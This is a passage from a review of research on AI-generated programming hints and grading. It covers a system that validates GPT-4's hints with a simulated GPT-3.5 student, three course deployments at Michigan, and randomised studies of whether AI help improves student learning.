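For program repair, the small gap in correctness has probably closed, but models still over-edit. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted bugs in correct solutions to 400 programming problems, so they knew the smallest possible fix for each. Even strong models such as GPT-5.5 often rewrote more than they needed to. Telling the models to preserve the existing code cut the excess by about a third and made slightly more of the repairs work. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), frontier models changed an average of 3.5 lines unnecessarily when predicting how a developer would edit a program. Neither study used beginners' programs or compared the models with tutors.

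Hints look better, though the evidence is indirect. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) reports on a university Python course in autumn 2025 that used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model. Of 442 hints, 92.5 per cent were rated helpful, about the same as the tutors' score in 2023. But another language model, GPT-4.1, did the rating, and no tutors wrote hints for comparison. GPT-4o-mini also wrote test cases meant to make the student's program fail, which takes more exact reasoning about the bug. Only 66 per cent of these were valid. Another 24 per cent would have failed a correct program as well, and 10 per cent revealed nothing. GPT-4 had much the same weakness in 2023, although a stronger model might not share it.

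*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested 171 combinations of model and prompt on grading a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken. The best combination differed from the human marks by an average of 1.64 points out of 35, while the two human graders differed from each other by 2.61. But a short instruction to grade strictly disrupted grading by 14 of the 17 open-weights models, whose parameters are public, and three of them stopped grading altogether.

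Jukiewicz (2025), in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, found much weaker agreement between models and teachers. Eighteen models marked 6,081 answers from an introductory programming course as incorrect, almost correct or correct. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the teachers and 0.75 is usually considered good, the best model reached 0.47 and GPT-5 only 0.38. All the models were stricter than the teachers, who gave an average of 0.73 points out of 1, compared with GPT-5's 0.41. Most models agreed closely with one another, but the study can't determine whether the teachers were lenient or the models share the same mistakes.

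Other studies found the same inconsistency. The literature review in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) cites a pilot with 191 students in which AI and human scores were not significantly correlated, and an evaluation across several courses in which they were highly correlated. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement on 761 psychology assignments depended on the model, the prompt and the university. A good result in one course is therefore weak evidence that AI grading will match human grading in another.

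Newer models had made only modest progress on visual tasks by 2025. In *TurtleAI*, Wen, Staub and Singla (2026) asked models to write Python code to reproduce drawings in 102 exercises for grades 3 to 6 from the XLogoOnline platform. GPT-4o succeeded on 26.5 per cent of them, GPT-5 on 27.5 per cent and OpenAI's o3 on 40.2 per cent. The study has no scores for pupils, and its models are well behind today's. The exercises also differ considerably from the mazes, so it remains unclear whether current models can solve the mazes as well as a ten-year-old.

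In 2023, the widest gap between the models and human tutors was in writing a simpler exercise that reproduces the student's own bug, and there seem to be no newer figures for this task. PyTaskSyn's results are for exercises on a chosen theme and concept, which don't have to reproduce a bug. There also seem to be no newer comparisons with tutors for explaining a line of code or completing a student's half-written program.

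## Can AI hints be made reliable, and what happened when students used them?

To keep GPT-4's wrong hints from reaching beginners, the group's next system tests each hint on a weaker language model that simulates a student, and delivers nothing if the hint fails. *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* (Phung, Pădurean and colleagues, 2023) calls the system GPT4Hints-GPT3.5Val because GPT-4 writes the hints and GPT-3.5 validates them. The group presented it in 2024 at LAK, a learning analytics conference.

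The system's predecessor, PyFiXV (2023), explained syntax errors and used OpenAI's Codex-Edit model as the simulated student. Syntax errors are relatively easy to check, but the newer system has to handle any bug, including one that makes a program reach the right answer too slowly.

### How the system writes and checks a hint

One student in the paper wrote a palindrome checker that turns the string into a list of letters, reverses the list and compares the result with the original. But reversing the list changes the original too, so the program compares the list with itself and accepts every string.

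The system first runs the student's program on the exercise's tests and keeps the first test the program fails. For the palindrome program, the input was "hq", and the program returned 1 (a palindrome) instead of 0. GPT-4 then writes ten repairs. The system discards any that fail a test and keeps the one that differs from the student's program by the fewest tokens. In this example, the repair reversed a copy of the list. If none of the ten works, the system continues without a repair.

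These steps give GPT-4 information it could not get by itself, because it had no way to run the code. It receives the exercise, the student's program, the failed test and the repair, and writes a detailed explanation of the bug followed by a one-sentence hint. The explanation comes first because language models tend to reason better when they write out the steps. In the example, GPT-4 explained that the original list had changed and that a copy would fix the problem. In the hint, it only told the student to think about what Python does to a list when a function reverses it.

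Finally, GPT-3.5 tries to repair the student's program twenty times, ten times without the explanation and ten times with it. If n₁ repairs pass all the tests without the explanation and n₂ pass with it, the system accepts the hint when

n₂ ≥ n₁ and (n₂ ≥ 5 or n₂ ≥ n₁ + 2.5).

The palindrome hint passed, with 2 successes without the explanation and 6 with it. A result of 4 and 3 would fail because GPT-3.5 did worse with the explanation. A result of 0 and 2 would also fail because, although the explanation helped a little, 2 is less than both 5 and 2.5. The condition in brackets is for programs that GPT-3.5 can hardly ever repair unaided, since almost any explanation would satisfy n₂ ≥ n₁ for those.

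After a rejection, the system starts again from the beginning. After three, it gives the student no hint, and a human tutor could step in. The system rejected all three attempts for a program that merges two strings, which put the letters in the wrong order when the second string was longer. GPT-4's explanation attributed the error to the way the program cut up the longer string. Over the three rounds, GPT-3.5 repaired the program eight, six and five times out of ten without the explanation, and never with it.

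### Why a weaker student is a better test

GPT-4 is a worse simulated student than GPT-3.5 because it often repairs the program correctly even when the explanation is wrong, so its correct repairs are no evidence that the explanation was good. GPT-3.5 depends more on the explanation, so a bad one is more likely to lead to failed repairs. PyTaskSyn later used a weaker model in the same role to check exercises.

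The table shows the results on the 25 buggy programs from the 2023 comparison. The counts were calculated from the paper's percentages, and some end in a half because they are averages of two evaluators' verdicts.

| Source of the hints | Delivered | Good | Bad | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 25 | 16.5 | 8.5 | 66.0% |
| GPT-4 with the failed test | 25 | 18 | 7 | 72.0% |
| GPT-4 with the failed test and a repair | 25 | 20.5 | 4.5 | 82.0% |
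| Full system, with GPT-4 as the student | 23 | 19.5 | 3.5 | 84.8% |
| Full system, with GPT-3.5 as the student | 19 | 18 | 1 | 94.7% |
| Human tutors | 25 | 23 | 2 | 92.0% |

The full system's precision was slightly higher than the tutors', but its coverage was only 76 per cent, while the tutors always answered. So it gave about 18 students a good hint, while the tutors gave good hints to 23. Compared with GPT-4 without the filter, the full system reduced the number of students who got a bad hint from four or five to one, but it left six with no hint.

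Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many hints were bad to begin with. Phung and colleagues also tested the system on two exercises from an online data science course. On one, with 30 buggy programs, GPT-4 given a failed test and a repair already wrote about 28 good hints and 2 bad ones. The full system delivered 21 good hints and 1 bad one, so students got one fewer bad hint but about seven fewer good ones. As models improve, a filter like this will block fewer bad hints, and the good hints it withholds will matter more.

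The exact form of the acceptance rule made little difference as long as it compared n₂ with n₁. Requiring only that n₂ be at least n₁ did slightly better on the 25 programs, with 95.2 per cent precision and 84 per cent coverage. Dropping the comparison cut precision to 86.8 per cent. Testing the explanation instead of the hint the student would see also helped. When GPT-3.5 was given only the one-sentence hint, precision fell to 89.3 per cent and coverage to 56 per cent, probably because a short hint changes the model's success rate too little to measure.

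The differences are small, and the samples total only 79 programs. As in the 2023 comparison, the two tutors were also the evaluators, and no students took part. The method also needs a good set of tests for every exercise, and it can check only whether an explanation leads to a working program, which is not always what the student wanted help with.

### Three runs of a real course

The group then gave hints to students in a four-week introduction to data science in Python, part of an online master's programme at the University of Michigan. Students worked in notebooks with a hint button beside each exercise, and could rate each hint as helpful or unhelpful.

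The debugging hints came from the first part of the method, in which the system ran the student's program, GPT-4 or its successor GPT-4o repaired it, and the model wrote an explanation and a hint. None of the three runs used simulated students to filter the hints, so the results show how students reacted to unfiltered hints but do not test the filter.

The system sent the students' code to OpenAI. Running a small model on the student's own computer could avoid this. Kotalwar, Gotovos and Singla explored that option in *Hints-in-Browser* (NeurIPS 2024), a benchmark of language models for programming feedback.

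The first run produced the hints used in the 2025 comparison of students' and experts' ratings. In that run, 34 of the 74 students on the course asked for hints and received 158 in total. Two experts approved 105 of the 139 rated hints (76 per cent), but the students found only 79 helpful (57 per cent). Even the experts' figure is well below the 92 and 93 per cent that unfiltered hints scored on the two data science exercises in the earlier study. The comparison is rough because the experts and the prompt had changed, but two exercises were probably too few to predict how the hints would do in a whole course.

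Students were less satisfied than the experts mainly because they wanted more detail or had a different problem in mind. Students could write down what they thought was wrong before they asked for a hint, but the system did not pass these notes to GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore had to infer the problem from the code, which partly explains the second complaint. In two other cases, the student had written nothing yet or was on entirely the wrong track, and got a hint about a minor bug. Phung and colleagues could not explain why students did not like 11 of the 37 hints that only the experts liked.

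Students also liked 11 hints that the experts rejected. Most of these were partly wrong, and the students may have used the part that was right. The researchers later reworked the prompts for the 16 hints that had failed the longer rubric, for example by adding the student's notes or earlier hints. The new hints passed that rubric, but no students tried them.

### Planning hints and better results

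In the second run, reported in *Plan More, Debug Less*, Phung, Choi and colleagues (2025) offered 102 students three kinds of hint. Planning hints help students work out the steps of a solution, debugging hints help them find bugs, and optimization hints suggest how to make working code faster or clearer. Students could have up to five hints per exercise and chose the kind themselves. This time the model also received any notes students wrote.

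Students asked for 411 debugging hints, 258 planning hints and 56 optimization hints. They rated planning hints higher than debugging hints and spent longer on them, taking a median of 14 minutes rather than 7 before their next hint or submission. On harder exercises they asked for more debugging hints but not more planning hints, although a plan is probably most useful there.

Students who asked for a planning hint on an exercise were more likely to eventually solve it than students who asked for no hint (p = 0.013). The study can't show that the hints caused this, because students who had needed few attempts in the first assignment asked for more hints, especially planning hints, and might have done better anyway. The pattern held in both the stronger and the weaker group, though it wasn't always statistically significant. Grades averaged over 92 per cent because students could resubmit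 their work, so hints had little room to improve them.

Such associations can be misleading. Students who asked for an optimization hint did worse on easy exercises (p = 0.039), but the hints may not have been the cause. When the researchers read the code, they found that most of these students were stuck on a bug and had asked for the wrong kind of hint.

### Asking an instructor when the AI fails

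The third run, described in *Closing the Loop* (Phung, Choi and colleagues, 2026), added a way for students to send a problem to an instructor if they rated a hint as unhelpful. Of the 82 students, 71 asked for hints. They received 673 and rated 146 (22 per cent) as unhelpful, compared with 38 per cent of all hints delivered in the first run. The newer model and the students' notes may both have helped, but the students were different, and the third run also offered planning and optimization hints.

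Only nine students asked the instructor for help, making 16 requests in total, all about debugging hints. The wait may be one reason, since an AI hint took about 20 seconds while the instructor's reply took 13.5 hours on average, mostly because the instructor was offline. Students kept coding while they waited, but they solved the exercise before the reply arrived in only a quarter of the cases.

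Some instructor replies were clearly better than the AI's. One student had to find the airlines with the most flights and the fewest delays. GPT-4o suggested making two ranking columns, but the student had already made them and didn't know what to do next. The instructor explained how to sort by several columns at once and linked to an example.

Overall, though, only seven of the 16 replies were good. The others were wrong, too vague, unclear or about something other than the student's main problem. The instructor did worst where the AI had also been wrong, giving poor replies in six of those seven cases. These may have been the hardest problems, since students sent in only the ones the AI had failed to solve.

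The result is weak evidence about instructors in general, because one instructor wrote all the replies and one of the paper's authors judged them. The instructor also could not ask the student questions or find out whether a reply had helped. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that having a person handle the cases the AI gets wrong makes a system safe.

### Do students learn more with AI help?

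Every student in the three Michigan runs could ask for hints, so there were no students without access to compare them with. None of the runs measured how much the hints helped students learn. Other researchers have run randomised experiments on this question, and the closest to the group's work was at the Technical University of Munich (TUM).

The experiment compared Iris, an AI tutor that gives hints but withholds full solutions, with ordinary ChatGPT and with no AI. Students without AI could still use traditional web resources, according to TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026). Everyone had 90 minutes for a Java exercise on adding up numbers in parallel and took a knowledge test before and after. The exercise scores below come from TUM's *Study Results*. The learning figures come from Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence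 on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) and show, in standard deviations (SD), how much more each AI group's knowledge improved than that of the students without AI.

| Group | Students | Exercise score | Extra learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 88 | 71.8% | −0.01 SD |
| Iris | 91 | 57.5% | −0.07 SD |
| No AI | 96 | 29.9% | – |

AI help roughly doubled the exercise scores but made no detectable difference to learning, as all three groups improved on the test by similar amounts. Students rated ChatGPT as more helpful with the exercise than Iris, although they learned no more from it. This is a reason for caution about the Michigan ratings, because a hint that students find helpful doesn't necessarily teach them more.

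The experiment covered one exercise in one session, so a semester of hints might have a different effect. The researchers did not test the students again later. They also kept only 275 of the original 452 participants, which could have made the groups less comparable.

A smaller experiment at the University of New South Wales found a disadvantage to using ChatGPT. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave students three short tasks in the language C, with either ChatGPT or a web search without AI. They assigned students to the two groups largely at random, while balancing gender, and analysed results from 55 students. The ChatGPT group scored 89 per cent on the tasks, compared with 69 per cent for the web search group. But in a quiz 48 hours later, the ChatGPT group scored 39 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the web search group.

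The gap already appeared in a quiz right after the tasks, so the ChatGPT group seems to have learned less rather than forgotten faster. Some questions were about details of the student's own code, and people remember less about code they didn't write, so the quiz is better evidence of how well students remembered the tasks than of how well they could program. ChatGPT could also write the whole solution, which Singla's group tries to avoid in its hints.

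Two other randomised studies tested hints in real courses. In the Python course that Heickal and Lan studied, students who got hints in plain language completed more exercises and reached correct solutions faster than students with no AI feedback. The study did not include a later test without help. In *To Tell or to Ask?* (2026), Liding, Osmolovskiy and colleagues compared Socratic and targeted AI hints among 178 beginners. Students with Socratic hints took longer, made more attempts and repeated more errors, and there was no sign that they did better in the long term. The first Michigan prompt had asked GPT-4 to be as Socratic as possible, which may have slowed students down without teaching them more.

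The wider evidence is more encouraging, but less so for programming. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 randomised studies from all subjects and found that access to AI raised scores on later tests without AI by 0.19 SD on average. Three of the 14 were about programming, including the TUM experiment. Another, with 69 children and teenagers, found no difference straight after the course and a possible benefit a week later. The third ran two small experiments and reported gains of 0.25 and 0.42 SD, neither statistically significant.

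How students use the AI may matter more than whether they have it. Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that encouraged some students to use an AI tool for learning instead of getting answers, for example with a prompt that withheld solutions. In four, those students did better on later tests than students who used the same tool without that guidance. The experiment comparing Iris with ChatGPT was one of the two exceptions.
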